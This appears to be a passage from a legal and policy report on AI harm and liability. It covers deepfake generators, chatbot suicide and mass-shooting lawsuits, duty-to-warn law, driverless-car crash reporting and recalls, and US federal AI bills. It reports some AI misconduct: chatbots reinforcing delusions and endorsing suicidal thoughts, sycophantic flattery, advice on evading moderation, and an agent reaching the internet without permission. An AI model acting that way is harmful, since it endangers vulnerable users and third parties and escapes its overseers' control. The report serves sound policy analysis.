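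Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. She has a good case for Grok on X, since the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risk. The argument is weaker for a standalone app or a small nudify site, which the Act's duties for the largest platforms don't cover. The Commission's separate power to restrict a general-purpose model would not apply to most of those sites either.

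### xAI's position and the free-speech objection

X's position in January was that the people who typed the prompts were responsible. Its safety account said they would be treated like people who upload illegal content, and X gave that statement to the BBC, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X also promised to suspend their accounts and report illegal material to the police. But a person who uploads a picture already has it, whereas xAI's own system made these pictures. Punishing one user also leaves the feature available to others.

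Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, replied in a post, quoted in Radio Royal's *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation ongoing*, that free speech "is not the freedom to violate consent". His reply answers anyone who defends the images themselves, but not the more careful objection that fast takedown rules also remove lawful speech.

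Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the Take It Down Act encourages platforms to remove lawful images. A platform has 48 hours to decide. It risks a fine if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith, so the safe choice is to delete. The Act also gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest the removal. A politician could use a false request to suppress an embarrassing but lawful news photograph during the last days of a campaign.

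Supporters of fast removal can reply that a platform can restore a photograph it removed by mistake but can't retrieve a fake nude that thousands of people have saved. This argument is persuasive for most private victims but much less so for the news photograph, which may be worthless if it is restored after the election. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and still require platforms to notify the person who posted the image, hear an appeal quickly and penalise knowingly false requests.

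A rule about the generator is less of a problem, because refusing to make a picture deletes nothing already published. Such a rule can still block lawful work if an overcautious developer makes its filters too broad. The European Parliament and Council defend the EU ban as closely tailored because it permits images made with consent, cartoonish depictions and nudes of unidentifiable people, and requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose systems.

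## Chatbot deaths, threats of violence and the duty to act on known danger

When a teenager dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, or a banned user commits a mass shooting, the laws on image generators and incident reports offer the families very little. SB 53, for example, doesn't cover a death that follows a chatbot's advice to one person. The families have mostly sued under US common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. They usually have to show that the company owed someone a duty to act on a danger it knew or should have known about. By September 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*.

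### Warnings and recalls after a product is on the market

Product law mostly asks whether a product was safe when the company sold it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the common law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 10 of its 1998 volume on products makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) quotes the four conditions, all of which must hold:

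1. The seller was aware of a substantial danger to people or property from the product, or should have been.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Roderick Jenks suffered serious injuries in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Three years earlier, the family of a man who had died in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's lawyer asked for more details but apparently told nobody else at the company. Textron added the warning in 2008. The judge predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would accept section 10 and let Jenks's side present the claim at trial.

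Courts applying the law of Massachusetts, Iowa, Utah and several other states have also recognised a duty to warn after sale. Illinois generally has not, and federal judges have read the law of Mississippi and Oklahoma the same way. Even where the duty exists, a claim can fail on its facts. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the maker of a ventilator's motor had no duty to warn users about a possible fire hazard.

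The duty to recall is much narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order made under a statute or regulation requires the recall, or if the seller voluntarily starts a recall and then conducts it carelessly. Courts limit the duty mainly because finding and replacing thousands of machines is expensive, and because a regulator can weigh that expense against the danger better than a jury can. Bexis (2024), a blogger who sides with manufacturers, lists decisions from dozens of states that refuse to extend the duty further.

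That list includes California, where many of the chatbot cases are, but California's position is less clear than Bexis suggests. The 1993 decision he cites concerned a medicine for which the federal drug regulator had decided warnings were enough. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), a model jury instruction, lets an injured person win by proving that a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or refitted the product after learning it was dangerous. In a 1972 case, a California court thought a jury could find a manufacturer negligent even though it had told owners about the problem and offered to fix it for $500. No regulator has decided that warnings are enough for chatbots, so the jury instruction is probably a better guide than the 1993 decision.

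The Restatements also cover people who create a danger, even if they did nothing wrong. If a lorry breaks down just past a blind bend, the driver must take reasonable care to warn oncoming traffic, even if the breakdown was nobody's fault. A developer might similarly owe a duty to reduce a continuing risk that it discovers in a model it released carefully. Some states have adopted versions of this rule, but it isn't settled whether an injured person could use it to get around the limits on recalls.

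### How these rules fit software

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can satisfy the second of section 10's conditions far more easily than a golf-car maker, because it knows who its account holders are and can show them a warning when they next log in. But some of them may be unable to act on it. A warning that long conversations may worsen delusions probably won't help someone who already believes the chatbot is a secret messenger. To protect those users, the company would have to change or withdraw the model, which is closer to the recall that most courts refuse to order.

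The usual argument against recalls is weak for hosted software, because a developer can withdraw it without users having to return anything. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much. Courts could treat such a withdrawal as an ordinary precaution. They could also decide that only a regulator should choose whether to require one, although no US statute clearly gives an agency the power to recall chatbots, as one does for cars.

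It can also be hard to say when a chatbot's "sale" happens, because a developer may change the model many times during one subscription. If each conversation counts as a new supply of the product, the ordinary duty to warn applies every time and section 10 adds little.

A developer also cannot defend itself simply by showing that its competitors were just as careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owners were held at fault for not carrying a working radio. Few tugboats carried one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

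### What Tarasoff requires

A person generally has no common-law duty to stop someone else from committing a crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar told his doctors at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned and released him. He later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens.

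A California therapist can now meet the duty to protect a threatened person by making reasonable efforts to notify both that person and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit it and four have no such rule. It describes the duty's application to AI companies as unresolved.

The exception depends on the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist has professional training, sees a limited number of people and usually knows them well. A chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only through their accounts. But it may hold a longer and more candid record of someone's violent thoughts than any therapist does.

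### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the founders knew the risks because Google, where they had worked, had declined to release similar technology over safety concerns. She also alleged that her son had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and that nobody had alerted his family. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence. She didn't have to rely on a duty to protect third parties, because the person who died was the user.

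In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because what it tells a suicidal child is both an idea and a result of its design.

The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. Other courts don't have to follow this early ruling by one trial judge. An appeal might have resolved the question, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on confidential terms.

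Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December it said that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but that the company had never ended the conversations or told anyone. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless.

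They also alleged that OpenAI could have blocked these conversations because it already blocks requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they can prove it, this would be strong evidence that the precaution would have imposed little extra burden, since the company would already have built the tool. But recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than recognising a suicidal teenager, and ending the conversation abruptly might leave that teenager with nobody to talk to.

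OpenAI denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Metz reported for Bloomberg. A rule against discussing self-harm is a poor defence if the company can see users breaking it and keeps the service running.

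In February 2026 a San Francisco court placed twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, under common management. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The order covers only how the cases will proceed and leaves undecided whether ChatGPT is a product or its output is protected speech. No ruling on the merits of Raine is known.

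Another dispute, in both state and federal court, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the case over his suicide while the state case over his mother's death proceeds. The two courts could answer the same questions differently.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

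On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted 27 wounded.

OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact Canadian police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm that represents people suing OpenAI, but the Wall Street Journal had also reported that staff debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

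At the time, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In a letter to a Canadian minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning. This test can miss a serious threat because a person may reveal an intention to kill months before acting, or may never tell a chatbot the place or date.

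O'Leary's letter describes several changes, some of which OpenAI had made before the letter:

- The referral test no longer depends on a user discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.
- Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI will set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It will improve its detection of banned users who open new accounts, and periodically review the thresholds that its automated systems use.

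OpenAI said that it would have referred the account under its new criteria. It had adopted them "several months" before the letter, possibly while Van Rootselaar was still planning the attack. In the letter, OpenAI did not mention any review of users it had already banned for violent content. Such a review might have led it to refer her account, depending on when the new criteria took effect, and would have required no new monitoring.

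She got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the authorities had released her name. The company then gave it to the police. Altman later apologised in a local newspaper for not alerting the police to her first account.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

By September 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 37 claims over the shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the newest claims on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation. The province itself sued in San Francisco in October.

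OpenAI first responded that the cases belong in British Columbia. It argues that the witnesses and records are there and that the shooting raises questions about local policing, schools and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The choice of court also affects how much the families could receive, because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering and California has no such cap in ordinary negligence cases.

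On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal Van Rootselaar's conversations in full. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and privacy law as reasons to seal them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that she noted that no British Columbia authority had asked for secrecy and allowed redactions only for weapons instructions and references to third parties.

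A less redacted version of a motion that OpenAI had filed weeks earlier became public on 7 December. In it, OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's special duty to warn. It also says ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI says that after safety changes in the autumn of 2025, the attacker complained about the new version and her use fell by over 90%.

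The argument about therapists applies to only part of the case. The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack, and Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had given the attacker advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making 3D-printed guns. People and companies ordinarily have to take care that their own conduct doesn't injure others, even without a special relationship. A court could therefore decide that OpenAI had no duty to call the police and still let the families try to prove that ChatGPT helped the attacker. The 1,800 refusals are relevant to that claim but don't settle it, since a few useful answers could matter more.

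OpenAI has made a similar argument over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's claim that it could not have known what the attacker planned. That claim is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where employees read the conversations and discussed calling the police.

### Reporting users, privacy and false alarms

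Lior favours a narrow duty on AI companies to protect or warn. A therapist who warns someone breaks a strict promise of confidentiality, whereas users of a general chatbot have weaker privacy rights, and most large services already scan for dangerous content. The US Stored Communications Act allows, but does not require, a provider to give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life. However, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

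The main practical objection is the number of false alarms. Suppose a service has 300 million users, 300 of whom are planning an attack. Its software detects 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag 270 planners and about 300,000 harmless people, including novelists, angry teenagers and people describing their nightmares. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the harmless people and missed no planners, the police would still receive about 3,270 names, of which only about one in twelve would belong to a planner.

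A mistaken report to police can harm the user. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person, and an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can do much more harm. People who expect their chatbot to report them may also stop discussing violent thoughts with it, including people it might have persuaded to get help.

Lior also warns that a broad duty might lead companies to stop monitoring users so that they have nothing to report, though she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense. If a government compelled companies to search every conversation, it could violate the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches. Federal law avoids this problem for child sexual abuse material by requiring online services to report what they find without requiring them to search for it.

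A duty built the same way could apply only after human reviewers had banned a user for apparently planning violence and judged the threat credible, even if it was not imminent. Reports could go first to a team trained in threat assessment, which would decide whether to involve the local police. The companies already pay for the review, so the extra burden would be small. Such a duty would probably have covered Tumbler Ridge, but nobody can know whether the police would have stopped the attack. Tying the duty to bans would give reviewers a reason to ban fewer people, so the law would have to tie it to their finding about the threat.

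A company can also protect people without telling the police. Lior suggests restricting an account or contacting someone the user has named for emergencies. She cites a lawsuit over Google's Gemini. The suit alleges that Google's systems flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks before he killed himself and that the company never restricted it. In a case like his, telling the police could be a worse response than ending the conversation and calling his father.

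In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes use both Tumbler Ridge and the Grok images to argue that consumer chatbots should come under a new online safety law in Canada. A statute could set the threshold in advance. Under negligence law, a company learns whether its threshold was reasonable only when a jury considers it years after an attack.

### California's companion-chatbot laws

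California has replaced some of these general duties with specific ones. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. Operators who know that a user is a child must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the child of this and suggest a break every three hours, and take measures against sexually explicit material.

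People injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, and for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In a case like Raine, the family would no longer have to persuade a court that the operator owed its user some response to suicidal messages. They would still have to prove that the operator broke the statute and that the violation caused the injury. An operator that shows a helpline number and then continues a harmful conversation might argue that it followed its protocol.

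SB 1119, which its sponsors call Adam's Law after Adam Raine, would go further for children. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records that the Senate passed an earlier version by 39 votes to none. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators would have to assess the risks to children every year and undergo independent audits, but the audit reports would be confidential. The bill would also require age checks, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising, according to OpenAI's (2026) letter urging Newsom to support it.

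California's legislature passed SB 1119 in late August 2026 and sent it to Governor Newsom. A bill becomes law unless the governor vetoes it by the deadline, but the outcome for SB 1119 is unconfirmed, so its requirements can't yet be counted as law.

SB 243 would have done little about Tumbler Ridge. Its crisis protocol covers users who may harm themselves, not those who may harm others, and it doesn't require operators to tell the police or a parent.

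### Damages and orders to act now

Chatbot companies have changed their products while facing lawsuits. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it later added parental controls and alerts to parents when a teenager may be in distress. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending. No court had ordered these changes. The companies were also under pressure from regulators and legislators, so it's impossible to say how much the threat of damages contributed.

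Even so, Character.AI did not stop offering open-ended chats to children until about 13 months after Garcia sued. A company can also treat damages as a business expense if its product earns more than the lawsuits are likely to cost.

Under California law, an injured person suing for negligence can't use a later repair to prove that the company was careless, which removes one reason to delay repairs. This protection doesn't cover strict liability claims, so a company facing both kinds of claim still has some reason to worry that a fix will look like an admission.

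Damages also depend on the company's ability to pay. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and injured people must then share whatever is left with other creditors. A buyer can often acquire the product without taking on the old claims. If Character.AI went bankrupt, its platform could stay online under a new owner while people it harmed received only part of what a court would have awarded them.

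A court order can work much faster. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Her complaint, Edelson's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim for negligent entrustment, the rule that applies to someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver. About a week later, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

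This order comes much closer than damages to a duty to stop a continuing harm, but it covered only one account, which OpenAI had already suspended. A state can ask for broader orders. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general filed coordinated but separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. Someone outside the company must also know about the danger in time to seek an emergency order. The woman knew who was threatening her and that he used ChatGPT, but the families in Tumbler Ridge learned about the banned account only after the shooting.

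## Cruise's 2023 crash report and the rules for driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can order a recall of the software that drives a car. No US agency clearly has that power over chatbots. NHTSA treats automated driving software as motor vehicle equipment, so companies that make or run driverless cars must report crashes to the agency and repair safety defects. In 2023 Cruise, a driverless-taxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), left the worst part of a crash out of two of these reports.

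### When a company must report a crash

The reporting duty comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lists the companies it binds by name. They must report a crash on a public road in the United States if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

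- **Five calendar days** if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deploys. For driverless systems, a crash after which a vehicle needs towing also counts.
- **The 15th of the following month** for less serious crashes of driverless vehicles, such as those that cause more than $1,000 of property damage.

The reporting period starts the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice means information from any source inside or outside the company, including a news article or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified it. A company that doesn't yet have all the facts must file what it has and update the report later. An equivalent notice rule would have removed most of the doubt about when OpenAI discovered its incidents. OpenAI's reporting period would probably have started in late May 2026, when one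 of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission.

The form requires a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. NHTSA intends to publish the reports, and companies can ask it to withhold only three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account. Companies face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily rate, a company that left one false report uncorrected for 31 days could owe about $864,000.

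The earlier, stricter version of the order required a report of a serious crash within one day and an update on the tenth day. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the 2025 changes as a significant easing. The order still covers prototypes on public roads, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash by calling the drive a test.

### The duty to recall

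The recall duty comes from a 1966 statute and applies even if there has been no crash. A manufacturer that decides its vehicle or equipment has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. It must also notify owners and fix the defect, free of charge unless the vehicle is at least 15 years old. If the manufacturer doesn't act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. Courts have mostly refused to create a duty this broad under common law.

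In a 1983 case against GM, a federal court held that a manufacturer's duty to recall arises when it decides that a defect exists, or when it should have decided so. The ruling limits a company's ability to delay a recall by never formally making that decision.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

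By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. That morning, Cruise staff described the crash to NHTSA by video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, according to the federal prosecutors' announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

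Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day. But the written report it filed that day omitted the dragging, and so did its follow-up report on 11 October, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the agency's 2024 settlement with Cruise. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on 3 November.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff had meant to disclose everything by letting the "video speak for itself". It also found that the company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed Cruise's car for the first collision. The firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it didn't interview the regulators. But it criticised its clients' reliance on the video as "fundamentally flawed", in a passage that the software engineer Dan Luu reproduces.

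The video explanation accounts for the meetings better than for the reports. The form specifically required an account of what happened after the crash, and Cruise had more than a week to correct the first report before it filed the second. A company that wanted to hide the dragging would be unlikely to send NHTSA a recording of it, but NHTSA said in its settlement announcement that it found the omission by watching video it had requested.

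California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not conclusively establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in the state, and Cruise then stopped its driverless operations nationwide. By then, its cars had been on the road for three weeks with software that might have caused another dragging. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November to update the software.

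### The penalties and the end of Cruise's taxi business

| Authority | Penalty | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two years of oversight, which NHTSA could extend by a year |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | A safety compliance programme and annual reports for three years |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Settlement of allegations that Cruise had covered up the incident |

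The California figure comes from Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In the criminal case, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record, intending to influence an investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case and could revive it if Cruise broke the agreement.

NHTSA's other terms were probably more useful than its fine. Cruise had to improve how it wrote crash reports, meet with NHTSA every 90 days, and regularly report its software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements. It also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them.

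The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had already lost its California permit and much of its staff because of the crash, but the penalties were too small to close the business.

Cruise filed incomplete reports despite the order's clear wording and its parent company's history. In 2015 GM had agreed to forfeit $900 million for hiding a deadly defect from NHTSA and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

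However, the wording made the omission easy to prove, because NHTSA could compare the required account with the video. California's SB 53 requires only a "short and plain" statement of an incident from AI developers, so a similarly selective account would be harder to punish. The recall law also required Cruise to repair its cars, regardless of what it had written in its crash reports.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

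Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has filed several recalls since December 2025. It owns all the cars and can usually update their software remotely, so none of them has to go back to a dealer.

| Fault and date of recall | Vehicles | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Moving off while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out (December 2025) | 3,067 | Waymo said it had finished the update in November 2025; NHTSA is examining whether it worked |
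| Driving into flood water on faster roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | No final fix when Waymo filed the recall |
| Entering construction zones on freeways (June 2026) | 3,871 | Waymo updated all the cars between 16 and 29 June |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | No final fix by the end of November |
| Responding poorly to officers directing traffic (November 2026) | 4,488 | Waymo finished the update on 6 November |

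The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company responded that same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) dates Waymo's notice to 1 May, the last of the five working days the law allows.

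NHTSA published the recall while Waymo was still developing a permanent fix. It told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy and reminded it to send eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. If companies could wait for a finished repair before announcing a defect, the public would wait longest to learn about the faults that were hardest to fix.

Waymo acted quickly in this case without an order from NHTSA. The recall law mainly put the defect and the temporary restrictions on the public record and required Waymo to keep reporting until it had a lasting solution.

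The school-bus recall shows why a regulator needs to check repairs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, is examining school-bus incidents that happened in Austin in January 2026, after Waymo had announced its fix. On 9 November NHTSA began reviewing whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. NHTSA could compare the incidents with the repair date because the recall had specified both the fault and that date.

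The freeway repair was also incomplete. After thirteen incidents in April and May, Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving until it had new software, and it began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California's DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. It filed another recall on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

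Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the October and November freeway incidents. The standing order covers only crashes, so it wouldn't have required Waymo to report these near misses. The recall law did apply, because the fault created a risk. SB 53, by contrast, usually wouldn't require a developer to report a near miss or make a repair.

Waymo has to fix a particular defect in its cars even if, as the company says, they have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An AI developer under a similar law couldn't defend a dangerous fault by pointing out that its model was helpful or safe on average.

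Waymo also had to report a crash with a pedestrian after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, on 28 January. According to Waymo, the child had run out from behind a parked car and had minor injuries, so the company had less to lose by being open than Cruise did.

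### What general-purpose AI lacks

These rules depend on an identifiable product, an event that companies can count, and a regulator with the expertise to judge both. General-purpose AI partly meets each of these conditions.

To carry out a recall, a company must know which products are affected and be able to reach every copy. Waymo could list 3,791 affected systems and restrict them all in a day. A developer that keeps good records can do much the same with a model on its own servers, but not with weights that other people have downloaded. Confirming that a general-purpose model is fixed is also harder. Waymo can test whether a car stops for a school bus, but a developer can't test every conversation in which a chatbot might encourage a suicidal user.

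Crashes are easy to count because each involves a physical impact on a public road, though NHTSA says companies have sometimes misclassified the type of driving system involved. Some AI incidents are as distinct as a crash, such as the theft of model weights or an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. Lawmakers could require reports of these incidents without first settling how to count the many harms from general-purpose AI that don't occur at a single moment, such as a user's worsening delusion. The standing order covers prototypes on public roads, which is a precedent for including unreleased models.

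The United States has no regulator for general-purpose AI with NHTSA's powers, though the European Commission can order a model's recall. An expert regulator is the easiest of the three to supply, because a legislature can create one. The legislature may also want to require permits. California's DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars within 22 days of the crash by suspending its permits, while NHTSA's fine took almost a year.

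### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation requires accident reports but also has a voluntary system that rewards people for admitting mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington and killed all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly avoided crashing, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removed their names and shared the lessons. It now receives around 100,000 reports a year. The aviation regulator normally waives a fine or licence suspension for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes get no protection, so an equivalent rule would not have protected Cruise. In 1981 Charles Billings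 and Edward Cheaney found that more than 70% of the early reports involved problems in passing information between people, a pattern that investigators would struggle to see in a few crashes. But voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear being fired, so a similar system for AI would have to protect people from their employers as well as from the regulator.

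## Federal proposals for one standard covering all major developers

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would create the federal regulator that general-purpose AI lacks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican.

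*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the SAFE AI Act clearly sets the same binding minimum safety requirements for every major developer.

### What each proposal would do

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced the first version of FRONTIER on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The proposal relies on private inspectors. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the July version, describes two checks. An "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. A third-party auditor would certify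 that each large developer follows its own framework.

The adequacy check would partly fix a weakness in California's SB 53, which lets companies write vague frameworks. But two verification organisations could reach different conclusions about similar frameworks, and if developers choose their own verifier, more lenient verifiers may get more business. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

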